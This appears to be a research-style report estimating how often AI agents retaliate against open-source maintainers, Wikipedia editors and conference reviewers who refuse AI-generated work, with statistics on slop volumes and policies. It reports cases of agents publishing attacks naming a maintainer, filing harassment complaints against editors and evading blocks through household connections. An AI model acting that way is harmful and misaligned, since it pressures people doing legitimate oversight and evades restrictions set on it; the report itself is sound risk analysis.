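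The developers of the open model Apertus tried to make it invent a lawsuit against private individuals and give false biographies of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model refused in the vast majority of cases, although the results varied a lot with the language and the name. A model that refuses to invent an accusation may still repeat one it finds on a website.

None of this gives a figure for *d* in hours or money. Nobody has followed the targets of such attacks to see whether they lost jobs, contracts or invitations.

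### Reasons to think the risk is small

The matplotlib attack is still the only well-documented case of its kind, despite the publicity it received and the enormous growth in the use of agents since. If such attacks were common, Matias would have had more than one to link to. This is a good argument that public attacks are rare, but a weaker one for private attacks, which might never come to light.

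The sceptic can also argue that people are behind the attacks, and that agents may only have made an old practice easier. An operator may have ordered the post about Shambaugh, Ash acted on Shapira's instructions, and people harassed journalists and other gatekeepers long before agents existed. The sceptic may be right, but that doesn't lower *p*, which covers ordered attacks as well as unprompted ones. It does affect which remedies would work, because better training against unprompted blackmail won't protect someone from an operator who asks an agent for a critical blog post and leaves out the reason.

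Finally, publicity can favour the target. Most of the comments Shambaugh saw supported him, and anyone who looks him up now will find his own account and a good deal of press coverage. The hot-dog experiment offers some support for this. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider later published a page naming herself the champion, but the AI tool she was trying to fool kept naming Germain. Germain told Scientific American that the most likely reason was the number of other pages that already mentioned his victory. Friendly coverage of a target might crowd out a hostile page in the same way.

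However, one of the pages that helped Germain was his own BBC article, which explained that the victory was made up. If he is right about the cause, a rebuttal that repeats an accusation could help it persist. Shambaugh also got so much coverage because his case was new, and journalists are unlikely to keep writing about such attacks on maintainers once they become common.

### What range for *p* the evidence allows

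With one known attack, a rough estimate is possible. Let *R* be the number of traced refusals of AI-produced work since February 2026, in all roles together, and *v* the share of attacks that become public. The best estimate is then

*p* = 1 / (*R* × *v*)

Both *R* and *v* are guesses. Moltbook alone had 2.6 million registered agents within weeks, according to Shapira and colleagues, and many more people paste in text from chatbots. Even if most of those agents never submit work, 10,000 traced refusals across software, encyclopedias, research and journalism seems a cautious minimum. The number could be a million or more.

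| Traced refusals (*R*) | *p* if every attack becomes public | *p* if one attack in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The estimates run from one in a million to one in a thousand. Chance widens the range, because the one known attack could be an unusually low count. If *p* were high enough to produce 4.7 public attacks on average, there would still be a 5% probability of seeing one or none. Assuming the fewest refusals and the most hidden attacks, this gives an upper limit of about 1 in 210. The lower end is even less certain, since the only known attack may have been a fluke.

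The value of 0.01 in the invented scoring example is therefore too high as an average for all refusals. At one in a thousand, the maintainer would lose two hours a year instead of 20, and at one in a million, about seven seconds. In the same example, legal cover was worth buying only if more than 1 in 200 traced refusals led to an attack, and even the upper limit is just below that.

But the average covers two different groups. Most refused work probably comes from people who pasted in a chatbot's text, with no agent that could retaliate. Suppose only 500 of 10,000 refusals go to agents with their own accounts and a means of publishing. If one attack in ten becomes public, *p* for this group would be 1 in 50, and a maintainer who turned away 50 such agents a year could expect about one attack a year. Somebody would surely have noticed attacks on that scale, so 1 in 50 is best treated as an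 upper limit. Still, a value near 0.01 remains possible for people who mostly refuse autonomous agents, and for them legal cover could be worth the money. Before comparing two roles, a scorer should find out what share of each role's refused work comes from agents that can publish a reply.

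## Assessing volunteer software maintainers

Software maintainers probably reject more work from autonomous agents than other gatekeepers do, because an agent with a GitHub account can do almost everything a human contributor can. Nobody has counted these rejections, but enough agents have submitted work that some projects now explicitly ban them.

### How a refusal comes to carry one person's name

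Anyone can copy an open-source project's code and change the copy, but only maintainers can change the official version. An outsider who wants a change adopted opens a pull request, which shows the edits line by line and has a comment thread. One or more maintainers check whether the change works and suits the project's design. They then merge it into the official code, ask for revisions or close the request.

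Even when the whole team agrees to refuse a pull request, one person closes it, and GitHub shows that person's account name in the thread, which anyone can read on a public project. Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop (low-quality AI output). Two of them separately recorded who had closed each request, using only GitHub's web pages, and their agreement score was a perfect 1.0. So *a*, the chance of tracing a refusal to a named person, is close to 1 for any maintainer whose account carries a real name.

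Most of the maintainers in the study gave no reason for marking or closing a request. That saves time, but it lets a disappointed contributor, human or AI, make up a motive for the maintainer.

People usually report security flaws more privately, since a public description would help attackers before a fix is ready. The reporter writes to a small security team, which decides whether the flaw is real and how serious it is. Some teams later publish the whole exchange, even for reports they rejected.

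### How many refusals a maintainer makes

Raskin and colleagues searched 10,000 popular, mature GitHub projects for pull requests with terms such as "slop" or "ai spam" in the title or label. The monthly number rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed at about that level through July. Only 76 projects had any, and half of those had fewer than five. Transformers, a widely used library for AI models, had 454, and Click, a Python tool, had 291, which together made up 42% of the total.

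These figures greatly undercount refused AI work, because many maintainers close requests without labelling them. They also can't show how much of the work came from autonomous agents. But they do suggest that *N*, the number of refusals a year, varies enormously between maintainers. Suppose one traced refusal in a thousand draws an attack, which is near the top of the plausible range for refusals in general, and the maintainer spends 40 hours dealing with each attack alone. A maintainer who closes five AI-written requests a year would then lose an average of 12 minutes a year, and one who closes 300 would lose 12 hours.

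*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (Afroz, Miller and colleagues, 2026) looks for the same pressure without relying on labels. It uses more than two million pull requests and issues from 294 widely used projects to estimate how 2025 would have gone if earlier trends had continued. Pull requests rose and the share merged fell. For people who contributed only once, the merge rate was 18% below the projection. This method attributes the effects of any other changes in 2025 to AI, and contributors abandoned some of the unmerged requests themselves. Still, more requests and a lower merge rate almost certainly mean that maintainers refused more of them.

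Security reports have grown even faster at some projects. Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, estimated in Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* that popular projects used to receive two or three a week and less popular ones about one a month. Some now get hundreds at once, and each report can take two to eight hours that nobody has set aside. Robinson said many people who submit reports can't answer follow-up questions about the flaws they describe, which suggests that an AI tool or agent did the work. James Ranson, who maintains the smaller project Trickster, told Axios, "We're all just praying that we don't become the next target of this."

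### What happened at curl

curl, the data-transfer tool, has perhaps thirty billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else. Its founder and lead developer is Daniel Stenberg. Stenberg, in *The pressure*, describes a project with few people and a reputation he takes personally, because much of the world treats curl and him as the same thing.

From April 2019, curl ran a bug bounty that paid people more than $100,000 in total for reporting 87 confirmed vulnerabilities. In earlier years more than 15% of reports had been real, but in 2025 fewer than 5% were. Stenberg blamed AI slop, worse reports from humans, and reporters who would argue at length for a finding but not help fix it. Curl ended the bounty on 31 January 2026 to remove the incentive to invent flaws. It also moved its reports from the HackerOne platform to GitHub, found GitHub's system inadequate, and returned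 to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards.

The slop then stopped, but by April curl was getting reports at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all were written with AI, and 15% to 16% identified real vulnerabilities, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects told him they saw the same trend. Ending the bounty may have driven off the worst reporters, but AI models were also getting better at finding flaws, so it is hard to say how much the policy change achieved.

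Refusals have not fallen as reports have improved. By May curl was receiving more than one report a day. At one a day and a 16% confirmation rate, the team would turn down about 310 claims a year, compared with about 170 at half that volume and a 5% rate, which was roughly the situation in 2025. Many of the newer refusals are milder, since about 43% of reports in 2026 described an ordinary bug that was worth fixing but was not a security flaw. In those cases the bug gets fixed, but the reporter doesn't get credit for a vulnerability.

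The curl maintainers stopped taking security reports for July. *curl summer of bliss* (Stenberg, 2026) announced the break and exempted customers with paid support contracts, so any company worried about the gap could have bought one. *What the bliss taught us* (Stenberg, 2026) reported that no company did. The maintainers felt relief within days and had time for pull requests and new code again.

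The reports resumed in August, and by October Stenberg was describing all the key maintainers as "brought to the brink". Since 26 October curl has asked people to report minor flaws, which are over 90% of submissions, as public issues on GitHub. In *Scrutinize our assessments*, Stenberg invites anyone to comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability and how serious it is. This may spread the work, but it also makes each refusal public while the reporter is still arguing, which creates a new risk that the quarrel will attract an audience. curl already published rejected reports once it had dealt with them, so *a* has probably changed little.

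Some of the reports now come from AI companies at the project's own request. In November, Anthropic's scanning service sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers accepted five as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and rejected the other four, according to Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*. A company that runs such a service has its own reputation to protect and a contact who can answer complaints. Maintainers can therefore probably reject its findings much more safely than the same findings from an anonymous operator's agent, although both add to their workload.

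### What a written AI policy changes

More projects are writing down what AI use they will accept. In September 2026, Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli published *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, a study of the 2,000 most popular active projects on GitHub. They found AI policies in 245 of them and added 36 from other well-known projects and organisations. Of these 281 policies, 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code contributions, 14.9% forbid it, and the rest don't address code.

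Only 26 of the policies, about 9%, list a ban on autonomous agents among their measures against slop, and some of these bans name OpenClaw. (The study's figure of 13.8% is a share of the 188 anti-slop measures it found.) The number of projects closed to unsupervised agents is higher, because 15 policies forbid AI for every kind of contribution and about two-thirds require a person to understand, test or review the work. An agent like MJ Rathbun would break most of those rules even if they don't mention agents.

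With a policy, a maintainer who refuses a request can link to a project rule instead of composing an argument, and colleagues who agreed to the rule have a reason to join the defence. That should reduce *d*, the damage from an attack, and slightly raise *c*, the share that others bear. It doesn't change *a*, because one account still closes the request, and Shambaugh was attacked even though Matplotlib had such a rule.

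A rule against AI-written work can also force a maintainer to accuse a contributor of using AI. Only 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' study disclosed that they had used it. In the other cases the maintainer had to infer it, sometimes from little more than a feeling that the code looked like AI. If the guess is wrong, an honest beginner has a real grievance. Maintainers can more easily defend a rule that contributors must explain a change in their own words, or show that it works, because they can reject the change without deciding who or what wrote the code.

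Some projects have gone further and removed individual maintainers from the decision. The drawing tool tldraw automatically closes every pull request from outside contributors, InfoQ (2026) reports. No maintainer's name is attached to a particular refusal, though an attacker could still target whoever announced the rule. The project also turns away beginners who might have become its next maintainers, which is Afroz and colleagues' main worry about such defences. Llama.cpp, a program for running language models, instead has a file telling unsupervised agents to stop and remove the project from their list of targets. This doesn't turn newcomers away, but it works only on agents that read the file and obey it.

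Publicly naming offenders might make attacks more likely. Three of the 281 policies provide for it. The Ghostty terminal project keeps a list of people who submit bad AI work and lets other projects use it, and the curl project says it publicly ridicules people who send it slop. This may deter people who care about their reputation, but an anonymous operator has little to lose, and an agent instructed to stand up to bullies could quote the ridicule in an attack. There is no evidence yet on which effect is larger, but a quiet ban seems safer for a maintainer with no one to help them.

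Most maintainers have no written rule to cite. Hora and colleagues found a policy in only about 12% of the popular projects, and policies are unlikely to be more common in smaller projects.

### Paid and unpaid maintainers

In mid-2024 Tidelift, a company that arranged payments to maintainers, surveyed more than 400 of them. Grams reports in *60% of maintainers are (still) not paid for their work* that 60% called themselves unpaid hobbyists, 24% earned some of their income from the work, and 12% earned most or all of it that way. Three-quarters of the unpaid group wanted to be paid. The respondents chose to take part, so the percentages may not hold for all maintainers, but the unpaid share was also 60% in the previous survey.

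Unpaid maintainers are also more likely to work alone. In the same survey, 61% of them had no co-maintainer, compared with 26% of paid maintainers. In an older Tidelift survey, 44% of all respondents worked alone and another 20% had one colleague.

Many software projects, including popular ones, have only one maintainer. Open Source Security (2025) examined a catalogue of 11.8 million projects and found that about 7 million had a single maintainer, with the number unknown for another 4 million. Among the 13,000 or so most-downloaded packages on npm, the main source of ready-made JavaScript code, about half had one maintainer. The evidence conflicts for the most popular packages. Open Source Security found that only one of the ten packages with over a billion monthly downloads had a single maintainer, whereas Commit's *State of npm Supply Chain Trust* (2026), an audit by a company that scores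 packages for trustworthiness, reports that seven of the top ten did. Either way, many maintainers have no colleague who could take over responding to a hostile thread for a day.

Suppose a company or foundation employs someone to do the same reviewing. GitHub still shows that person's name, so *a* doesn't change. *N* probably rises, because someone with a full working week reviews more than someone with a few evenings. If the employee makes four times as many refusals as the volunteer and nothing else differs, the employer has to absorb three-quarters of the damage to bring the employee's exposure down to the volunteer's. The employer can easily let the employee write a rebuttal during working hours, but is less certain to pay for a lawyer.

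The employee could also lose their job, though, because an attack can reach the manager who decides on their contract. A volunteer has no contract to lose, so an attack can more easily drive them to leave the project.

A maintainer can earn a salary without having an employer's protection. Stenberg has worked on curl full time since 2019, funded by support contracts, but no company owns curl and it belongs to no umbrella organisation, so nobody above him could issue a statement or take over a dispute. His pay gives him time to respond to an attack, but for everything else he depends on his fellow maintainers, much as a volunteer does. When scoring *c*, it is therefore better to ask who would answer an attack than whether the maintainer is paid.

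### Whether workload matters more than attacks

The evidence mostly supports the view that maintainers leave because they have too much to do, and that fear of an agent's blog post has very little to do with it. Grams reports in *Almost half of maintainers feel underappreciated and like the work is thankless* that 60% of maintainers in Tidelift's 2024 survey had quit or considered quitting. The figure was 59% in 2021 and 58% in 2023, so it was already high before anyone had an OpenClaw agent.

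Sonar, a software company, reports that 22% of the maintainers in the 2023 figure had quit and 36% had considered it. Their stated reasons were competing priorities (54%), loss of interest (51%), burnout (44%) and pay too low to make the work worthwhile (38%). In 2024, maintainers most often disliked poor or no pay, thankless work and stress. Stenberg attributes curl's October policy change entirely to the number of reports. The attack on Shambaugh made him keener to volunteer.

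The expected loss of time supports the same conclusion. Even at one attack per thousand refusals, the maintainer in the invented example loses an average of only two hours a year, and Robinson estimates that a single security report can take that long or longer.

Workload is also only part of the explanation. Afroz and colleagues quote volunteers who used to enjoy reviewing beginners' mistakes because they could see someone learning. One now feels they are doing "free work for robots". Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue but wouldn't restore that enjoyment.

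Overwork makes a maintainer easier to hurt. Forty hours of dealing with an attack is a nuisance to someone with free evenings, but it could make someone who already works fifty-hour weeks quit. Human attackers exploited overwork in the xz utils hack, uncovered in 2024, when they spent years manipulating Lasse Collin, the overstretched maintainer of a widely used compression tool. A maintainer who quit under such pressure might well give "burnout" as the reason in a survey, and the pressure would go unrecorded.

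For most projects, then, money meant to keep maintainers would do more good spent on another reviewer than on legal cover. A second reviewer also helps against attacks by sharing the refusals and the replies. This could be different at the few projects where one person turns away hundreds of autonomous agents a year. If one such refusal in a hundred led to an attack, which the evidence can't yet rule out, 300 refusals would take up 120 hours of that person's year, or three working weeks.

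## Assessing Wikipedia editors

A refusal on Wikipedia appears next to an account name, which for most editors is a pseudonym, whereas on GitHub it usually appears next to a real name.

Anyone can write for Wikipedia, but volunteer patrollers check every new article and either accept it or mark it for repair or deletion. In October 2016 the English edition created a special group for this work, the new page reviewers, because so much of it depends on judgement, according to *Special report* (2018) in The Signpost, Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper. Administrators, who are experienced editors elected by other editors, can delete articles and block accounts. They must give a reason for each block, and the software logs it permanently. A blocked user can normally still appeal on their own talk page, the message board attached to each account.

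A stranger can therefore trace almost any refusal to an account within minutes, but tracing it to a person is much harder unless the editor has given their name. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) quotes one influential editor only as Barkeep49, because he prefers not to disclose his real name, and another, Hannah Clover, by name. The chance of naming the person behind a refusal, *a*, is close to 1 for Clover and could be very low for Barkeep49, so a single average for Wikipedia editors would describe neither of them.

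### The TomWikiAssist case

In the first week of March 2026, a new account called TomWikiAssist began editing Wikipedia articles about AI safety and long-term forecasting. It also created several articles, including ones on Constitutional AI and Scalable Oversight, two approaches to making AI safer, and on Long Bets, a site for wagers about the distant future. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, the fullest account of the case, calls the Long Bets article a competent summary that could pass a casual review but not an expert one. Patrollers recognised the writing as AI-generated and flagged it on 6 March.

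The account soon admitted to being an AI agent built with Claude and OpenClaw. It added a notice to its user page saying so and took responsibility for checking its sources. An administrator called Chaotic Enby blocked it for running an unapproved bot. Wikipedia has allowed bots since 2002, but only with approval and human supervision. Another editor tried to stop the agent by technical means, and it was inactive for a few days.

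Less than a week later, Chaotic Enby asked on the agent's talk page what the agent had been for. The agent replied at length and volunteered its operator's full name. It said that the operator had set a general direction, that it had chosen the articles itself, and that nobody had reviewed the edits before they went live.

An editor tried again to stop the agent, this time without success, and it responded with a formal conduct complaint. It accused the editor of incivility for calling it a "clanker", an insult for robots, and of harassment for interfering with its part in the discussion. It also argued that asking who its operator was was a personal attack on a private individual. The block kept it from posting on the noticeboard where editors deal with such complaints, so it asked any uninvolved editor to file one for it. An administrator removed its access to the talk page instead.

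The agent then moved to sites that Wikipedia's administrators don't control. Its blog post of 12 March, *The Interrogation* (TomWikiAssist, 2026), concedes that the block was fair but presents the questions that followed as hostile. The post names two of the editors' accounts and, as The Wikipedian noted, leaves out the conduct complaint. The agent also wrote about the episode on Moltbook.

The operator was Bryan Jacobs, chief technology officer of Covexent, a financial software company. He later told a reporter that he "might have suggested" the agent write about its Wikipedia experience, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook After Getting Banned* (2026). He also called the ban an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to identify him. His remark makes it hard to treat the blog posts as the agent's own idea, but it is still unclear who thought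 of the complaint.

The case is a debatable example of a reputational attack. The complaint and the post were milder than the post about Shambaugh, and at least one accusation, about the insult, may have been accurate. But true claims count if someone uses them to pressure a gatekeeper, and a formal accusation of harassment puts pressure on an editor. Counting the case would double the estimates of *p*, the chance that a traced refusal draws an attack, which is a small change because those estimates already span a factor of a thousand.

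On 19 March editors reported a second suspected agent, HermeneuticMind, which had ignored warnings and routed its edits through household internet connections. It stopped without fighting back, and the editors blocked it.

### Why the complaint did less damage than the matplotlib post

MJ Rathbun put Shambaugh's full name in a headline and appealed to strangers who knew nothing about the project. TomWikiAssist mostly appealed to other Wikipedia editors, citing the site's own rules on civility and harassment. Those editors could read the whole exchange on the same page and already knew what the rules meant. They could also stop the complaint, whereas nobody at matplotlib could take down a post on the agent's own website.

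The accusations were against account names, so an employer who searches for the accused editor's real name won't find *The Interrogation* unless someone has connected that name to the account.

Several people also shared the decisions. Patrollers spotted the articles, one administrator blocked the account, and others joined the argument on the talk page. A wider discussion about defending Wikipedia against agents had begun in mid-February and drawn more than 36 participants. An attacker who wanted to blame one person would have had to choose among them, and the others could have defended that person. This raises *c*, the share of the damage that other people bear.

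But the protection came partly from the agent having admitted it was an AI and already being blocked when it complained. An agent that hid that it was an AI could take the same complaint to the noticeboard, where editors would have to treat it as a colleague's. The accused editor would then have to answer it, perhaps several times if the operator ran several accounts.

### The policy on AI-written text

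When TomWikiAssist appeared, English Wikipedia's guideline forbade only using language models to write new articles from scratch. On 20 March editors replaced it with a ban on using them to generate or rewrite any article content. Editors may still use a model's suggestions to copy-edit their own prose, provided the model adds no content of its own. They may also use a model to help translate articles from other language editions. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* reports that the vote for the ban was 40 to 2.

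Chaotic Enby, the administrator who had blocked TomWikiAssist, also proposed the new guideline. Earlier attempts at a broader rule had failed, but administrators were getting more and more reports about AI text, and Chaotic Enby told 404 Media that editors were being overwhelmed. The 404 Media article prints the administrator's real name beside the account name, and Adair prints the real name alone. An agent could therefore identify the person behind the block or the proposal with just a news search.

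German Wikipedia had gone further in February, after a more divided vote of 208 to 108. Its ban also covers discussion pages, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026), so an AI-written complaint against a German editor would break the rules. The editor could quickly answer the complaint by pointing this out, as long as somebody can tell that an AI wrote it.

Like a software maintainer, a patroller with a written rule can cite it but still has to guess who wrote a text. Since 24 September 2026, English Wikipedia's visual editor has warned people who paste in text with hidden traces of a chatbot. If the warning deters them, no editor has to refuse the text, and *N*, the number of refusals a year, falls. The warning will probably do little to deter agents, which don't need to paste anything into a visual editor.

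### How many people do the work

English Wikipedia had 838 administrators in October 2024, according to *Fueling Volunteer Growth* (Asikin-Garmager, Liou and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts the site. A more recent count is 818. In 2023, only 398 of the 911 administrators took an administrative action in a typical month.

The total also overstates how quickly Wikipedia is losing active administrators, because a rule that took effect in January 2023 removed many inactive ones at once, according to Wikipedia's list of desysoppings by month. But the active group is shrinking too. Of the 21 language editions with the most active administrators, the English one has had the largest net fall since 2018. Over the same period, its administrative actions doubled, from about 103,000 a month to 210,000 a month in 2024.

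If shared equally, that would be more than 500 actions a month for each active administrator. The median in the study is 19, so a small number of people, probably helped by automated tools, must do most of the work. Most of these actions have nothing to do with AI. But if refusals of AI text are distributed as unevenly, an average *N* will badly understate the exposure of the few administrators who handle most of them.

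The number of active patrollers is less clear. The Signpost counted 813 new page reviewers in October 2018, but that count is too old to show what has happened since AI text arrived. Backlogs are a poor substitute. Wikipedia's New Pages Patrol (NPP) newsletter reported 11,300 articles awaiting review in September 2023, the most in a long time. Wikipedia's NPP sorting list had 603 waiting on 25 March 2026, but that figure covers only science and technology.

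Harassment doesn't seem to be driving many administrators out. In late 2024 Asikin-Garmager and colleagues surveyed administrators on six language editions, and 805 of the 1,285 they invited responded. Although 68.7% reported abuse or harassment, 86.9% said they rarely or never considered quitting. The survey missed administrators who had already left, and it predates OpenClaw, but departures recorded in the logs have also stayed fairly steady. The shortage of administrators is mainly due to too few new ones joining.

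Attacks by agents might do more harm by putting off candidates for administrator than by driving out current administrators. Among editors who were eligible for the role but not interested, 34.7% gave fear of conflict with other editors as a reason. Far more wanted to concentrate on writing articles (66.2%) or thought the job would take too much time (54.7%). English Wikipedia has since added elections every five months as a second route to becoming an administrator. These may bring in more people, but candidates still need a good reputation among other editors. A public accusation against a pseudonymous account could therefore seriously hurt a prospective candidate's chances even if nobody learns their real name.

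### Campaigns to unmask editors

Some organisations have tried to find out who is behind editors' accounts. In January 2025 The Forward, a Jewish news outlet in New York, reported on documents in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, planned to "identify and target" editors it accused of publishing antisemitic content. The proposed methods included facial recognition, databases of hacked passwords, and fake accounts to trick editors into revealing themselves. In August 2025 two Republican members of Congress asked the Wikimedia Foundation for identifying details of editors disciplined by Wikipedia's arbitration committee.

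Private interests have an incentive to do the same. The New York Times reported that people working to improve Jeffrey Epstein's image after 2009 ran networks of fake accounts and tried to hack administrators' accounts. In *AI ban, newspapers disrupt archiving; and antisemitism complaints*, Bluerasberry, Bri and colleagues (2026) doubt the hacking claim because the newspaper gave no details and people who do this work often describe ordinary editing as hacking.

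Editors whose identities become known can face much worse than a hostile blog post. Repressive governments have sent editors to penal colonies, according to a summary of The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet*. Harrison (2025) recounts that an armed man took the stage at a Wikipedia conference in October 2025 and that two volunteers overpowered him. AI agents were not involved in either case, but an agent that published an editor's name could expose that editor to people far more dangerous than the agent's operator.

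### What the Wikimedia Foundation offers

The Foundation does not employ Wikipedia's editors or administrators, and it leaves editorial rules to them. One of its programmes can pay legal fees for administrators and some other volunteers who are sued over their work in those roles. Ordinary editors facing legal action over good-faith edits can also ask for help, though the Foundation decides case by case. It runs an emergency contact for threats of violence and can pass them to the police. It also withholds figures on the number of contributors in Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan to protect them, though some Russian editors protested against this, according to The Signpost's *News and notes* (2023).

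These protections are much better than anything most software maintainers have, but they address lawsuits and physical danger, and a post like *The Interrogation* involves neither. After such a post, an editor can expect help mainly from other volunteers, who can defend them on Wikipedia but have little influence over what an employer finds elsewhere.

### How much a pseudonym lowers exposure

The exposure formula includes only attacks on people whose names the attacker has found. For Wikipedia, it needs a small addition to cover attacks on accounts, which also take time to answer.

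Suppose an administrator refuses AI-written work 100 times a year, and one refusal in a thousand leads to an attack. An attack takes up 40 hours of the administrator's time if it reaches their real name and five hours if it reaches only their account. An administrator who edits under their own name would then lose an average of four hours a year, and one whom attackers can identify only 5% of the time would lose about 40 minutes. If other editors took on half the work of responding, the first would lose two hours and the second about 20 minutes. A maintainer who refused as much work and had no help would lose the full four hours.

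These inputs are guesses, and the chance of identification affects the result most. If AI tools that link pseudonyms to names raised that chance from 5% to 50%, the pseudonymous administrator's loss before any help would rise from 40 minutes to two and a quarter hours. That is more than half the loss of a colleague who had never hidden their name.

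## Assessing conference reviewers and area chairs who screen AI-generated research

Researchers whose papers are rejected usually know the reviewer only by a label such as "Reviewer 2", whereas Wikipedia contributors whose articles are rejected can complain about the editor by account name.

In many sciences, researchers present early results at conferences and publish the finished work in journals. In computer science, which includes most AI research, conferences are the final place of publication. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* that many of these conferences review full papers and are often at least as prestigious as journals. Their acceptance decisions therefore affect who gets jobs and funding in AI. Three of the largest machine learning conferences are the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), the International Conference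 on Learning Representations (ICLR), and the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS).

Researchers can also post papers without peer review on arXiv, a free online archive. But The Decoder reports that in computer science, arXiv now takes review articles and position papers (which argue for a view) only after a journal or conference has accepted them. For those papers, conferences control access to the archive too.

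Submissions to ICML rose from 6,538 in 2023 to 24,661 in 2026. AAAI received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about double the previous year's total, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people. Verma (2026) writes in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* that graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors do much of the peer review, and that reviewers are almost always unpaid.

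### From submission to decision

ICML 2026 is a good example of the process because Kim and colleagues, some of whom helped run the conference, give the number of people at each level.

1. The program chairs, who run the whole review, can reject a paper without a full review if it breaks the rules. This is called a desk rejection. ICML had four program chairs, and their names are public.

2. Reviewers read the paper, score it and recommend a decision. ICML had 17,886 of them, and those on its main track wrote about five reviews each. The area chair and the people above know a reviewer's name, but the authors do not.

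3. An area chair manages the reviewers, leads their discussion and recommends accepting or rejecting the paper. There were 1,728 area chairs, with about 14 submissions each. The conference's leaders know who handled a paper, but its authors normally don't.

4. A senior area chair supervises a group of area chairs and discusses borderline papers with them. ICML had 251, or one for about every 100 submissions. Conferences often publish the names of people at this level, but not who handled which paper.

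5. The program chairs make the final decision. Four people can't read 24,661 papers, so they have to rely heavily on the recommendations they receive.

ICML's separate track for position papers had its own two chairs, who made the final decisions there.

An angry author can therefore easily name the program chairs, who have probably not read the paper, but not the people who have. ICLR still publishes its reviews and discussions, while ICML publishes reviews only for accepted papers. An AI agent could quote a harsh ICLR review but couldn't name the reviewer. The chance of tracing a reviewer, *a*, isn't zero, since a leak in November 2025 exposed the names behind many ICLR submissions.

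The number of refusals per reviewer, *N*, is also small. ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026, and 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, or 4.2 each. The conference accepted 5,355 papers (27.4%), rejected 8,408 after review, and desk-rejected 779. Authors withdrew most of the rest. A typical reviewer therefore reviewed about three papers that didn't get in. Only some of those were AI-written, and nobody knows how many.

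### How ICLR caught invented references

ICLR let authors use language models if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. As complaints about AI-written papers grew in November 2025, ICLR announced that it would use AI detectors only to flag suspicious submissions. An area chair or senior area chair then had to find concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference, before the conference would act.

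Invented references were the easiest evidence to find. Software extracted the references from each submission and searched for them in bibliographic databases and on the web. It raised many false alarms, such as when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs checked the flagged references, and the program chairs then checked all of them again by hand. At least three people looked at each flagged paper. The conference rejected every paper with a confirmed invented reference and gave authors a way to appeal. ICLR doesn't say how many of the 779 desk rejections were for invented references.

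Rejecting a paper because it cites work that doesn't exist is probably about the safest way for reviewers and area chairs to refuse AI-written work. Anyone can check in minutes whether a cited paper exists, so an attack on the decision would be easy to rebut. Reviewers also don't have to prove that an AI wrote the paper, whereas software maintainers often have to guess whether an AI wrote a contribution. Authors whose references are real can appeal in private instead of complaining in public. However, the check catches only careless authors.

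### The human-writing rule at NeurIPS

The NeurIPS 2026 position paper track had a much stricter rule. Authors could use AI in their research, but in writing the paper they could use it only for copy-editing and similarly minor changes. The track chairs argued in their announcement that AI-generated text can differ from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it.

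The chairs enforced the rule with Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and gives the percentage that it classifies as AI-generated. Of 969 submissions, 273 (28.2%) scored 100%.

A passage can be flagged even if AI wrote only part of it, so the chairs ran the test again with shorter passages of about 100 words. The share of papers scoring 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. The test also missed more AI writing with the shorter passages, and three of ten papers that ChatGPT had written as a test scored below 90%.

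The chairs rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, with no appeal under normal circumstances:

- 77 scored at least 90%.
- 79 scored at least 80%, and an author either had another desk rejection or had submitted several papers alone.
- 22 scored at least 50%, although the authors had denied using AI or had not declared it.

Authors had until 15 June to prove that another 123 papers (12.7%) complied with the rule. They could do this with a version history showing that the paper's substance existed before the AI edits and that people had checked it afterwards.

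The chairs had fairly good evidence that Pangram rarely flags innocent authors. None of 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed, scored as high as 50%. Pangram also flagged none of the kinds of editing that the rule allowed, though the chairs tested this on only ten passages.

But readers can't check a Pangram score the way they can check a reference. An author who insists they wrote every word will find some sympathy, since most people have heard of detectors making mistakes. Authors also had no ordinary right to appeal the 178 rejections, so public complaint was one of the few ways they could object.

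Three track chairs and two assistant chairs signed the announcement with their full names. Any rejected author can therefore name the people responsible, so *a* is 1 for those five. The reviewers and area chairs on the same track remain anonymous.

### Whether reviewers notice machine-made papers

Reviewers judge whether a paper is correct, new and important. An AI-generated paper that seems to meet those standards can pass review, as one did in 2025. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe the AI Scientist, a system that comes up with an idea, runs the experiments on a computer and writes the paper. With the organisers' permission, they submitted three of its papers to an ICLR 2025 workshop. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers under review were AI-generated, but not which ones.

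One of the three papers received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would very likely have accepted it, but the researchers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, compared with 32% at the main conference, and the researchers judged none of the three papers good enough for the main conference. They had also picked the most promising outputs by hand. However, AI models have improved a great deal since, so the test is a poor guide to what would get through now.

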